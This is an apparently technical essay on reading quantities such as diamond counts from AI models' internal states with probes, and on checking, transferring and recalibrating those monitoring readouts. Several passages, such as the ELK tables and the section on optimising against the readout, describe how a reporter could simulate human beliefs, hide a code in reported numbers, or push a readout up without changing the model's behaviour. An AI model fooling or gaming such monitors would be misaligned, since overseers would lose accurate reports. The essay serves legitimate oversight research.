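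This also happened in practice, on the task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. With flexible maps, language models with random weights matched the algorithm for this task 100% of the time. So did very small trained models that couldn't do the task. But the maps needed for a perfect match became simpler as training progressed, so the required complexity is informative even when accuracy isn't.

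Allowing only linear maps blocks the proof but only partly solves the problem. A linear readout misses any count that the model stores in a nonlinear form. With 4,096 activations, it can also generally match any set of numbers on up to 4,097 examples. Testing on new examples exposes most of these accidental matches, but not memorised facts that recur. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe, for example, got 71% of the random tags right.

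A linear readout may also find a count that the network merely passed on from its input, for example if the input has a separate 1 for each occurrence of the word "diamond". Fitting the same readout to an untrained network of the same design can check for this. If the readout works there too, training didn't produce the count.

### Larger amounts than in the examples

A readout fitted to small amounts should also work on large ones. Suppose a model stores the logarithm of the number of diamonds, and an overseer fits a linear readout to examples with 1 to 10 diamonds. The readout fits these examples well, with an R² of about 0.91, but it returns 14 for 40 diamonds. A readout that has memorised familiar cases also fails this test, because none of those cases has 40 diamonds.

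Kondapaneni and Perona's readout passed a demanding version of this test. They set its scale using only pictures of zero and one object, and the network had trained on pictures of at most three. The estimates were still within 10–15% of the true number for up to 30 objects, the largest number tested, though they fell further below it as the number grew. The points formed a separate cluster for each number only up to about six to eight objects, so beyond that the line gives an estimate rather than an exact count.

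The network's performance on its own task didn't generalize nearly as well. It misnamed fewer than 1% of actions in scenes with up to three objects, but its errors rose steadily as the number of objects increased beyond that. So a readout of an amount can stay accurate where the network's behaviour fails, as also happened on the Go boards with more than 49 black stones.

If a readout fails on large amounts, the model may not represent them, or the readout may have the wrong form. Trying another form on the same states can distinguish these explanations. A readout that succeeds may still be measuring something else, such as area, which also rises with the number of squares. This is why Kondapaneni and Perona's study included comparisons of close numbers in pictures with about 24 squares as well as in pictures with about three.

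### Whether the model uses the amount

Lasri and colleagues tested whether BERT, a Google language model that fills in missing words, uses a number that probes can read from its state. The number was a very coarse count, either singular or plural. To fill the blank correctly in "The boy that holds the keys ___ to the movies", BERT has to give "goes" a higher probability than "go", which requires matching the verb to "boy" and ignoring "keys".

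Linear probes could read the number of a noun almost perfectly at every layer. To find out whether BERT used it, Lasri and colleagues fitted a probe with weights θ and removed its direction from each state *r*:

*r*′ = *r* − (θ·*r* / |θ|²) θ

They then fitted a new probe to what was left, removed that direction too, and repeated this until no linear probe could find the grammatical number. BERT got worse at choosing the verb, and the decline matched the loss of readable information. As a control, they also removed random directions.

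Removing grammatical number from the noun lowered accuracy only up to the eighth of BERT's twelve layers, while removing it from the position of the missing verb lowered accuracy only after the ninth, so the information moves from the noun to the verb's position. Most of it went through other words. Blocking the direct connection from the verb's position to the noun lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points, while blocking every word's connection to the noun lowered it by up to 40.

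BERT also stores number differently in nouns and verbs. Deleting the verbs' number directions from the noun states did not hurt the model's performance. An overseer who tested only those directions on nouns would have wrongly concluded that BERT doesn't use a noun's number.

Many researchers delete only the direction that their probe found. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, shows why this is not enough. In one task, a small transformer had to track how many brackets were open (the running count of opening brackets minus closing ones). A probe read this count perfectly from the first layer. After Jiang deleted the probe's direction, a newly fitted probe still read the count perfectly.

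His explanation is that the state can hold the same quantity twice, as in *h* = (*y*, *y*). A probe may use the first copy. Deleting that copy ruins the model's answers if the rest of the model also uses it, but has no effect if the rest of the model uses the second copy. The second copy stays in the state either way, so neither result shows whether the model could do without the quantity.

Deleting 32 directions found by repeated fitting reduced the transformer's advantage over guessing on the bracket task by 83%, compared with 4% for 32 random directions. Even after Jiang removed 100 of the layer's 128 dimensions, a new probe was right 31% of the time, where guessing would give 9%. In another task, tracking whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of 1s, deleting one direction reduced the models' advantage by at most 5%. Across these two tasks and a third, repeated deletion reduced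 the advantage by 78–98% in nine of ten combinations of task and model. In one run of the remaining combination, no linear probe could still find the answer, but the model gave it anyway, perhaps from a nonlinear copy.

The layer with the most accurate probe isn't necessarily the best place to intervene. In Pythia-160M, a small language model that Jiang trained further on brackets, the probe was most accurate at layer 11, but deleting the probe's direction did the most damage at layer 7.

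Deletion shows only that the model depends on something in those directions. For an amount, changing the value is more informative. If the readout measures the number of diamonds, raising the stored value by three should raise the model's answer by three and leave its other answers unchanged. Changing the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly moved its line breaks. But an intervention can succeed for the wrong reason. Jiang cites work by Makelov and colleagues in which a change to the state altered the output through a normally dormant pathway.

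### When a count is part of a world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, combine several of these checks into a definition. Let *W* be the real vault, and let α be the process that turns it into the network's input, such as a camera. The first part of the network, *f*₁, computes a state from this input. The state contains a model of the number of diamonds if there is a simple readout *g* such that

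*g*(*f*₁(α(*W*))) = φ(*W*)

where φ is a simple description of the vault, in this case the true number. In practice the two sides only have to agree approximately. The authors add conditions to exclude trivial cases.

| Condition | What it requires of a count | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | No equally simple readout of the *input* gives the number | A number that was already in the data |
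| Emergent | No equally simple readout of the *output* gives the number | A number that the task demanded |
| Causal | The number predicts some aspect of the output, including after an intervention | A number that the model doesn't use |

A network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews had a neuron that tracked whether the review was positive or negative. When researchers fixed the neuron at one value, the network wrote positive reviews, and at another value it wrote negative ones. The neuron is a causal but partial model of what the network does, because it doesn't determine the next character.

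The conditions are meant for scientists who want to know what training has produced, and an overseer can relax some of them. For example, a model that has learned to answer "how many diamonds?" fails the "emergent" condition because the number is in its output, but its internal count may still be good for inspection. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg also allow for a *local* world model, which explains a network's behaviour only on some inputs. A readout that passes the checks on written inventories might therefore need to pass them all again on photographs.

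Good behaviour doesn't imply a world model under this definition. A program could play noughts and crosses perfectly by looking up every sequence of moves in a table, without representing the board.

### Labels that record what a person would count

In the review example, φ was a human judgement of whether the review was positive. Labels for diamonds often come from people too, and people can be wrong in ways that a powerful model can predict.

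Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu (2021) described this problem in ARC's report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. The system includes a model that predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people choose the sequences whose predicted video looks good. In some of these sequences, a thief takes the diamond and leaves something that makes the camera's picture look normal. To predict the video, the model may well have to represent the theft. The people want to train a "reporter", a readout that answers questions from the model's internal state, to tell them whether the diamond is still there.

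Researchers can train a reporter on cases where they are confident of the answer, but two very different reporters give the same answers in all of those cases. For a vault with forty diamonds, a *direct translator* finds what the model represents about the diamonds and puts it into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe.

| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
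|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 40 |
| The owner removes ten in view of the camera | 30 | 30 |
| A thief removes ten and covers the lens with a photograph of the full tray | 30 | 40 |

The human simulator, which reports the number of diamonds a viewer would count, can pass every check above. That number isn't the same as area or length, it extends to large amounts, and it can be simple to read. It can also be causal, because changing it in the internal state would change the video that the model predicts.

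In the report, ARC proposes remedies and looks for a plausible story in which each one fails. The main remedies are meant either to improve the labels or to make training favour the direct translator.

| Remedy | Why it might help | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Give the people who label the data more sensors, time and AI assistance | They make fewer mistakes | The model may know of tampering that even they can't detect, and the reporter can learn to simulate the better-informed person |
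| Prefer simple reporters | Simulating a person seems complicated | If the model's concepts are very unlike human ones, translating them may be more complicated still |
| Prefer fast reporters | The translator doesn't have to reproduce a person's reasoning | Translation may take longer than the simulation |
| Penalise reporters that depend on the predicted video | The diamond's location is a cause of the video, not a result of it | The simulator can use earlier parts of the state, from which it can infer what the video will show |
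| Reward answers that help another AI system with its own task | True answers should be more useful | The simulator can hide useful information in details of its answers that people ignore |

The problem with speed is especially serious for amounts. If the model represents each diamond separately and stores no total, the direct translator has to find them all and add them up, while the human simulator may only need to reproduce a person's rough estimate. A number could also easily hide a code. For example, a reporter could return 40.0030, which people would read as forty and another system could read as thirty.

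ARC wants a method that works even in the worst case, so one consistent story in which a proposal fails is enough for ARC to reject it. These counterexamples therefore don't show that the remedies fail on real models. A human simulator might be rare in practice, and we can't tell from the thought experiment how likely one is. ARC's later work on gliders approaches the same problem differently, by flagging cases where the usual explanation for a reading doesn't apply.

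Experimenters can partly test a readout by staging thefts, showing the people who label the data only the camera's view, and withholding the true counts from them. If ten of the 40 stones are missing and the readout still gives 40, it is probably a human simulator, provided that the model represents the theft. A readout that gives 30 has passed, but only for kinds of tampering that the experimenters could think of and the model could understand.

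### Optimising against the readout

All of these checks test the readout on states that were not selected for a high reading. A readout that passes them may still be inaccurate when a system searches for plans or states that make the reading high.

Suppose a search compares 1,000 plans that all leave exactly 40 diamonds in the vault, and the readout has random errors with a standard deviation of 2. The highest reading will average about 46.5, and the extra 6.5 is entirely error. This error grows only slowly as the search compares more plans.

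Rare large errors are more dangerous. Suppose one plan in 100,000 puts a photograph of a thousand diamonds in front of the camera, and the readout returns 1,000. A test on 10,000 random plans has about a 90% chance of including no such plan, so the readout would probably pass with a low average error. A search through a million plans would find about ten of them and choose one.

Training a model to raise the reading can do more damage, because training changes the internal state directly. If a linear readout of 4,096 activations has weights that are all 0.05 or −0.05, moving each activation by only 0.1 in the direction of its weight raises the reading by about 20 diamonds, whatever is in the vault. The state may also hold two copies of the amount, as in Jiang's example. If the readout uses one copy and the model acts on the other, training can raise the first and leave the second unchanged.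 The model would then behave as though it had 40 diamonds while the readout returned 60.

A readout is therefore safer to use for inspection than as a training target. If a system does search for plans with high readings, someone should check the plans it selected rather than a random sample, starting with those that have the highest readings. The check is to count the stones in the vault after a plan has been carried out.

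## Repeating the count across models and across hypotheses

An overseer who has tested a readout on one model will usually want to use it on others, because developers retrain and replace their networks. But the direction that tracks the number of diamonds in one network may have nothing to do with diamonds in the next. The same problem can arise inside a single reasoner that weighs many hypotheses about the world, each with its own way of representing diamonds. To get the expected number of diamonds, a program has to count them in every hypothesis and average the counts, weighted by each hypothesis's probability.

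The overseer has more options with networks than with hypotheses. A new network can process the same labelled photographs as the old one, so the overseer can check the old readout against the labels and fit a new one if necessary. A hypothesis describes one particular world, and usually nobody can give it a tray with a known number of stones and see what changes.

### Arbitrary programs

Arbital presents an extreme form of the problem using AIXI, a theoretical agent whose hypotheses are all the programs that could produce its sensory input. No general rule finds the diamonds in an arbitrary program, and there are too many programs to write a separate counter for each. Even if AIXI considered only programs of up to 100 bits, there could be more than 10³⁰ of them.

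Arbital gives the example of a program that makes its predictions by simulating a superintelligent civilisation. A counter that searched this program for carbon atoms might find plenty, but they would belong to the simulated universe. The program would contain the real total only if someone in the civilisation had worked it out. The civilisation only has to predict images from AIXI's webcam, so it may never have calculated how many diamonds are in a closed vault.

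### A fixed atomic format

An obvious response is to allow only hypotheses in a format that a counter can read. Arbital describes an agent called AIXI-atomic, which considers only simulations of atoms as physicists understood them around 1900. Every hypothesis lists its atoms and their bonds in the same way, so one function can count the diamond in all of them. Arbital assumes that the agent has rules that reproduce every experiment its programmers know about, and a simple function that links each simulated universe to the agent's webcam.

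But real atoms have nuclei and obey quantum mechanics. Once AIXI-atomic sees experiments that its programmers didn't know about, none of its hypotheses can represent the real world directly. The simplest one that still fits is probably a universe of old-fashioned atoms containing an enormous computer, which simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the webcam. The counter still runs without an error, but it now counts the diamonds in the universe around the computer. It misses the diamonds in the vault, which exist only as data in the computer's simulation. An agent that used this counter as its goal would try to make diamonds in the imaginary universe outside the computer.

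Today's programmers could use a quantum format instead, but Arbital argues that this format could break, because people have known about quantum fields for less than a century and may yet discover something underneath them. It expects the format to break long before then, since a system that found a more efficient way to represent diamonds would change its format without any new physics.

### Averaging when one hypothesis is unreadable

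Suppose a reasoner has three hypotheses about a vault. The first has probability 0.6 and represents 100 diamonds. The second has probability 0.3 and represents 120. The third has probability 0.1, and the counter can't read it.

| Treatment of the unreadable hypothesis | Expected number |
|---|---|
| Score it as 0 | 0.6 × 100 + 0.3 × 120 = 96 |
| Leave it out and rescale the other probabilities | 96 / 0.9 ≈ 107 |
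| Use its true value, if that is 5,000 | 96 + 0.1 × 5,000 = 596 |

Leaving the hypothesis out amounts to assuming that it agrees with the average of the others, though it may look more cautious than scoring it as zero. For an agent choosing between plans, the two rules rank the plans the same way as long as the plans don't affect the probabilities, because dividing every total by 0.9 doesn't change their order. Neither rule accounts for a plan's effects in the unreadable hypothesis. Suppose another plan would raise the readable counts to 110 and 130 but leave no diamonds in the unreadable hypothesis. Its expected number is 105, far below 596, but an agent using either rule would choose it because 105 is more than 96.

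Arbital makes the same point about AIXI-atomic. An agent that gives no probability to universes made of quarks acts exactly like one that believes in them but values them all equally. In both cases, only universes with indivisible carbon atoms affect its choices.

The error grows as evidence favours the unreadable hypothesis. If its probability rises to 0.91 and the others fall to 0.06 and 0.03, scoring it as zero gives 9.6 diamonds, as if most of them were gone. Leaving it out still gives 107, but that figure now comes from hypotheses with only 9% of the probability. An overseer should therefore always see the unreadable hypothesis's probability next to the count. The median can also help, since with the original probabilities it is 100 whatever the count under the unreadable hypothesis, but it doesn't show that the count could be 5,000.

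### The same diamonds at several levels

Arbital expects a realistic system to use a multi-level map rather than represent everything atom by atom. The map might represent an aeroplane by its wings for aerodynamics and by its atoms for chemistry. This creates a risk of double counting. Suppose a model has one record for a vault of 40 diamonds, one for a necklace with 12 of them, one for a tray with the other 28, and one for each stone. A program that adds up the diamonds in every record will return 40 + 12 + 28 + 40 = 120.

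Counting only the individual entries solves this if the model has an entry for every stone. But a system saves effort by filling in details only where it needs them. If it has entries for just 15 stones, counting those gives 15, and adding them to the vault's record of 40 gives 55. A correct counter needs links that show which entries are parts of which larger things, so it can count the 15 stones as part of the 40.

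The levels may also disagree. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems that arise when an agent is part of the world it reasons about, notes that models at different levels don't line up perfectly and may contradict each other. If the vault's record gives 40 stones and the detailed entries give 39, the counter needs a rule for choosing between them. Arbital's article says nobody had yet proposed a way to do probability theory with multi-level maps, even assuming unlimited computing power, and suggests starting with only two levels.

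### Looking for a diamond category

The hope on Arbital is that a better language for hypotheses would make their contents visible. One candidate is the dynamic Bayesian network, which lists variables and how each depends on others over time. In such a network, a program can at least look for the cause of a picture. In a richer language with objects and categories, the best hypothesis might already contain a category for diamonds, perhaps number 803,844 in a list that a program could search. But a general-purpose language can also describe a simulation of some other program, which would hide the diamonds again. The modular induction proposal, with its prototypes and pointers, has the same weakness.

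Even with a readable list, the program has to recognise the right category. It could match a description, and Arbital suggests looking for things made of six of one kind of particle, six of another and six of a third, each bound to four similar things in a tetrahedron. The program could repeat the search whenever the representation changed. But requiring six neutrons excludes carbon-13, which has seven and makes up about 1% of natural carbon. Since an atom and all four of its neighbours would have to qualify, the search would miss about 5% of the atoms in a natural diamond. It could also match things that aren't real diamonds, such as the model's representation of a chemist's computer simulation.

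Alternatively, the program could identify diamonds as whatever causes pictures that people have labelled "diamond". This requires no chemistry, but a picture has many causes, including the lamp, the lens and the photographer. The cause of the *label* is a person's belief that the picture shows a diamond, which a good fake can also produce. The search could therefore end up with the human simulator's idea of a diamond. Arbital also warns that if distant superintelligences ran many simulations of the AI, the AI might conclude that they were the most probable cause of its sensory data.

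When several categories match, Arbital recommends asking the programmers instead of averaging. Averaging a count of 40 stones with a count of 4 × 10²³ atoms gives a useless number. But the agent must first find its programmers in its model of the world. If it defines them as things made of carbon atoms, a change in physics could make them as hard to find as the diamonds.

### Translating a new model into the old one

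Programmers who already have a counter for an old model might keep it and translate the new model's states into the old model's. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) works out such a translation for models with a limited number of hidden states. In these models, the probability of each next state depends on the current state and the agent's action, and the probability of each sensor reading depends on the state. The old and new models have the same actions and sensors but different states.

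The translation is a table φ that gives, for each new state, a probability for every old state. Another table, ψ, translates from old to new. Let *T*ˣ be the table of probabilities for moving between states after action *x*, let *A* be the table of probabilities for sensor readings, and let the subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models. De Blanc chooses φ and ψ to make these approximations as close as possible for every action:

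*T*₁ˣ ≈ ψ *T*₀ˣ φ  and  *A*₁ ≈ *A*₀ φ

*T*₀ˣ ≈ φ *T*₁ˣ ψ  and  *A*₀ ≈ *A*₁ ψ

The first formula means that translating a new state into the old model, predicting an action's effect there, and translating the result back should give the new model's prediction. He measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and minimises the sum.

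In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns the corridor has five locations. In the best of ten runs, de Blanc's program matched each end with the same end of the old corridor, the second location with the old second, and the fourth with the old third. It matched the new middle location with the old second and third, with a probability of about one half each. The agent's goal therefore remained the right end, as intended.

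The same table can translate a count. If the old counter gave 0, 10, 20 and 30 diamonds within reach at the four locations, averaging with φ gives 0, 10, 15, 20 and 30 at the five. But an average can't be higher than the largest number in it, so if no state of the old model contains more than 120 diamonds, the translation can't return 5,000, whatever the new model represents. The method also relies only on how states behave, so if diamonds and perfect glass copies had the same effects on the sensors, exchanging them in φ would fit just as well. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it takes too much computation for large models.

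### Amounts that any suitable model determines

De Blanc's method looks for the best available translation, which may be a poor one. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when an exact translation is guaranteed to exist. A latent variable is something that a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly, such as the contents of a vault behind two inspection reports. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a model of two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂, with latents Λᴬ and Λᴮ. The theorem makes two assumptions:

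- Both models give the same probability to every combination of *X*₁ and *X*₂.
- In each model, the latent accounts for the whole connection between the observations. For anyone who knows the latent, learning *X*₁ gives no further information about *X*₂.

Under these assumptions, Λᴬ is guaranteed to be a function of Λᴮ, whatever latent Bob uses, if and only if *X*₁ and *X*₂ each determine Λᴬ on their own.

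To prove this, suppose each observation determines Λᴬ, so that it can be computed from either *X*₁ or *X*₂. Given Bob's latent, the observations are independent, so Λᴬ must be independent of itself. A variable independent of itself has only one possible value, so Bob's latent determines Λᴬ. For the converse, Bob could use *X*₁ itself as his latent, because the observations are independent given *X*₁. The guarantee must cover this choice, so *X*₁ must determine Λᴬ. The same argument applies to *X*₂.

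The first half of the proof is useful for counts because it holds even if Alice's latent doesn't account for the whole connection. Suppose inspectors make complete inventories of a locked vault on Monday and Tuesday, and each inventory includes the number of diamonds. Any latent that fully explains why the inventories agree must determine that number. If instead one camera shows the left half of the vault and another shows the right half, and the contents of the halves are unrelated, neither view determines the total. Bob then needs no latent, because there is no connection to explain.

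The theorem also has an approximate version. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does it again. The two batches almost always have the same majority side, so knowing one batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority side of the other. The theorem guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority side, which is about the uncertainty of a yes/no answer that is wrong once in 60 times.

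The theorem guarantees that a function from Bob's latent to the number exists, but it doesn't tell an overseer what the function is or how long it takes to compute. For example, Bob's latent could be an encrypted inventory, which the overseer may be unable to decrypt in practice. The theorem also requires both models to make the same predictions, but an AI that knows about a theft will predict the next honest inventory better than an overseer who doesn't.

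### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, in comments on Arbital's article, argued that the difficulty comes from the toy goal, which leads people to write a model of the world by hand. He would instead define behaviour in terms of what the system perceives and let it learn what words refer to. The process that taught the system what a "programmer" is could teach it again after a change in physics, though more likely its idea of a programmer would adjust along with its other beliefs. He accepted that getting agents to care about the real world may be a genuine problem, but thought this was a strange way to describe it.

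The objection works well against the story about atoms, which depends on programmers fixing a format in advance. Arbital itself uses the story to argue against doing that. But the objection works less well against the broader problem, because a concept learned from perceptions may be a concept of how things look, as Christiano's later example of the covered camera illustrates. Even if a system's idea of a diamond adjusts smoothly to new physics, the system may still store that idea in a form that the overseer's counter can't read.

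Experiments can partly show how much a system's concepts change when the rest of it changes. Nobody can run AIXI, but researchers have compared neural networks with one another and with their own retrained versions.

### How similar number codes are

Two networks can encode the same similarities between numbers using different activations, just as two maps of a city can show the same distances with different directions at the top. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared the embeddings of number tokens in eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. For each pair of models, they checked whether numbers with similar embeddings in one also had similar embeddings in the other. The similarities always matched better than those for randomly chosen word pieces, though some Phi models matched the others less well.

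They also broke the embeddings down into waves, and the 63 strongest frequencies were the same in all eight models. The perfect agreement is partly due to how they chose the cutoff, since 63 was the largest number that produced it. But other word pieces didn't show the same pattern, so the similarity is probably real.

The code also changes little between layers. Štefánik and colleagues fitted readouts to all but one of a model's layers and tested them on the remaining one. In six models, accuracy was close to 100% for every intermediate layer, while the first and last layers were harder to read. Because they fitted the readouts separately for each model, their results suggest that the same form of readout will work on many models, but not that the readout's weights can be copied from one model to another. The text used for fitting also matters. In Llama 3.2 1B, readouts fitted to ordinary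 prose also worked on arithmetic prompts, but those fitted to arithmetic prompts worked badly on prose.

This research is about written numbers, and totals that a model has to accumulate may vary more. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* compared how two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B represent bracket depth, indentation, table position and number size. The models represented quantities they could work out from the current token as clean one-dimensional curves. Their representations were more complicated or incoherent for quantities that required combining information from several places. The number of diamonds mentioned in a story is a quantity of this second kind.

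### The character count in open models

The curve Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to track line length is a better test, because the model has to do the counting. Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, looked for this curve in models with public weights. They wrapped 1,000 web documents into 150-character lines and fitted linear readouts of the position in the line at every layer. The last column of the table converts their R² into a typical error, assuming all positions are about equally common.

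| Model | Best layer | R² | Approximate typical error, in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.868 | 16 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.852 | 17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.791 | 20 |
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.744 | 22 |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.724 | 23 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.491 | 31 |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 35 |

In the stronger models, the positions lie in order along a smooth curve, and there are features that each respond to their own range of positions. But these readouts are much less precise than the one Gurnee and colleagues fitted to Claude, which had an R² of 0.985. The best layer is never one of the first two, whereas Claude's count is already precise in its first two layers. The open models' curves are also more compact. Three directions capture 94–98% of the variation in every model except GPT-2, while Claude's curve needs six to capture 95%.

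In Llama, Qwen and Gemma-2-9B, the curve makes one full turn in about 155 characters, close to the line length. Sinii and Balagansky used only one line length, so the length of the turn may depend on the texts rather than the models. Todd and colleagues fitted a helix to the curve in Llama-3.1-8B and found that the fit became much worse when they extended the range to 20–300 characters. An overseer therefore shouldn't assume that a curve continues in the same way beyond the counts used to find it.

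How well a linear readout works also doesn't predict how well a model uses the count. The readout was slightly better for Pythia-160m than for Pythia-410m, but the smaller model correctly predicted only 36% of the line breaks, compared with 64% for the larger one. The readout for Gemma-3-4B had a typical error of about 31 characters, yet the Gemma 3 models predicted 64–75% of line breaks correctly. Gemma-3-4B may therefore store the count in a form that a linear readout captures poorly. Model size doesn't explain the differences either, since the largest GPT-2 predicted only 20% correctly, far below the smaller Pythia-410m. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that the training data matters more.

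### Moving a readout to another network

Copying a readout's weights into an unrelated network makes no sense, because the activations have different meanings and often differ in number. One solution is to fit a linear map between the networks by running both on the same ordinary texts. Suppose network A has a working readout *w*·*h*ᴬ + *c*, and that a map *M* with a constant *b* predicts A's state from B's:

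*h*ᴬ ≈ *M h*ᴮ + *b*

Substituting this into the readout gives

(*M*ᵀ*w*)·*h*ᴮ + *w*·*b* + *c*

where *M*ᵀ is *M* with its rows and columns exchanged. The new weights are therefore *M*ᵀ*w*, the rule given in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026). The map must run from the new network to the old one, although the probe moves in the opposite direction. For a count, the constant *w*·*b* matters too, because omitting it would shift every reading by the same amount.

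In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) transfer probes between models without fitting a map. They give every model the same few hundred example texts, called anchors, and describe any new text by the angles between its internal state and the states for the anchors. With 300 anchors, this gives 300 numbers whatever the size of the model, so a probe fitted to one model's angles can run on another's. On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of their advantage over guessing, but the results varied by task. In predicting the right answer to a two-choice question, where guessing scores 50, the score fell only from 96.2 to 95.9 on one set of questions but from 89.1 to 72.5 on another.

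Results can also vary by subject. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved probes from Pythia-70m to Pythia-160m. The probes worked reasonably well on most datasets but not on those about code and language, where they needed refitting.

These experiments moved probes that classify texts, which is easier than moving a count. The score that Bakker and Louizos report is the chance that a random positive example gets a higher reading than a random negative one, so it depends only on the order of the readings. A readout that returned five more than twice the number of diamonds would order the vaults correctly and get a perfect score, but it would return 85 for a vault with 40 diamonds.

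### Probes after further training

A probe seems more likely to work on a retrained version of the same network. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) fitted probes for harmful requests to four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a version further trained on reasoning written by a stronger model. The direction separating harmful from harmless requests had rotated by 17–35°, but on the main test set the chance that a harmful request scored above a harmless one changed by only −1.1 to +2.7 percentage points.

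The threshold was less stable. On a different set of requests, which sounded harmful but weren't, the probes wrongly flagged 29–42% in the base models and 38–68% in the models trained on reasoning. So the order of the readings can stay the same after retraining while their level shifts.

Rotation alone could cause a large error in a count. Suppose each diamond moves the state as far as before, but in a direction 30° from the old one. The old readout would rise by 0.87 (the cosine of 30°) per diamond, so 40 diamonds would raise it by about 35 instead of 40.

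Even two probes that point in nearly the same direction can give different readings. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trained a model to play 30 personas and fitted a new truth probe to each version. The new probes were almost parallel to the original (cosine about 0.97). But replacing the original probe with a new one lowered the average score by 0.40, while training the persona into the model lowered it by 0.32. An overseer who compared readings from the two probes might mistake the change of probe for a change in the model.

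A readout can also fail when only the prompt changes. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) tested probes that scored 0.77–0.83 on a model's states from the original prompt and 0.16–0.73 on its states from adapted prompts. Padding the prompt to the same length lowered the scores similarly, so a change of position may be enough to disrupt a probe.

### What to recalibrate for each new model

The overseer should keep a set of labelled inputs that covers the whole range of amounts, and run the old readout on them with every new model. If the readings still lie on a straight line, correcting the scale and the constant may be enough. Suppose the old readout returns 12 for ten diamonds and 38 for forty. Each diamond then adds 26/30, or about 0.87, and the corrected count is

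*n* = (reading − 3.33) / 0.867

With seventy diamonds, the reading should be 64. If it is 55, the relation is no longer linear, and the overseer needs a different form of readout or a different layer. This kind of correction takes far fewer labelled examples than fitting thousands of weights. If the scale is known and single readings have a random error of 4 diamonds, 50 examples are enough to estimate the constant to within about 0.6.

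If the correction fails, the overseer should search all the layers again, since the best layer for line length ranged from 3 to 18 in the open models. A tally needs a new threshold, and its hit and false-alarm rates must be measured again.

The overseer also has to measure the largest reliable count again. In the two models that *Count Me If You Can* examined, large counts were packed much more closely together than small ones, and this crowding may begin at a different number in another model. The overseer should repeat the interventions too, because a new model may store the same count but use it differently. If only the prompt has changed, a check on the labelled inputs is a sensible minimum.
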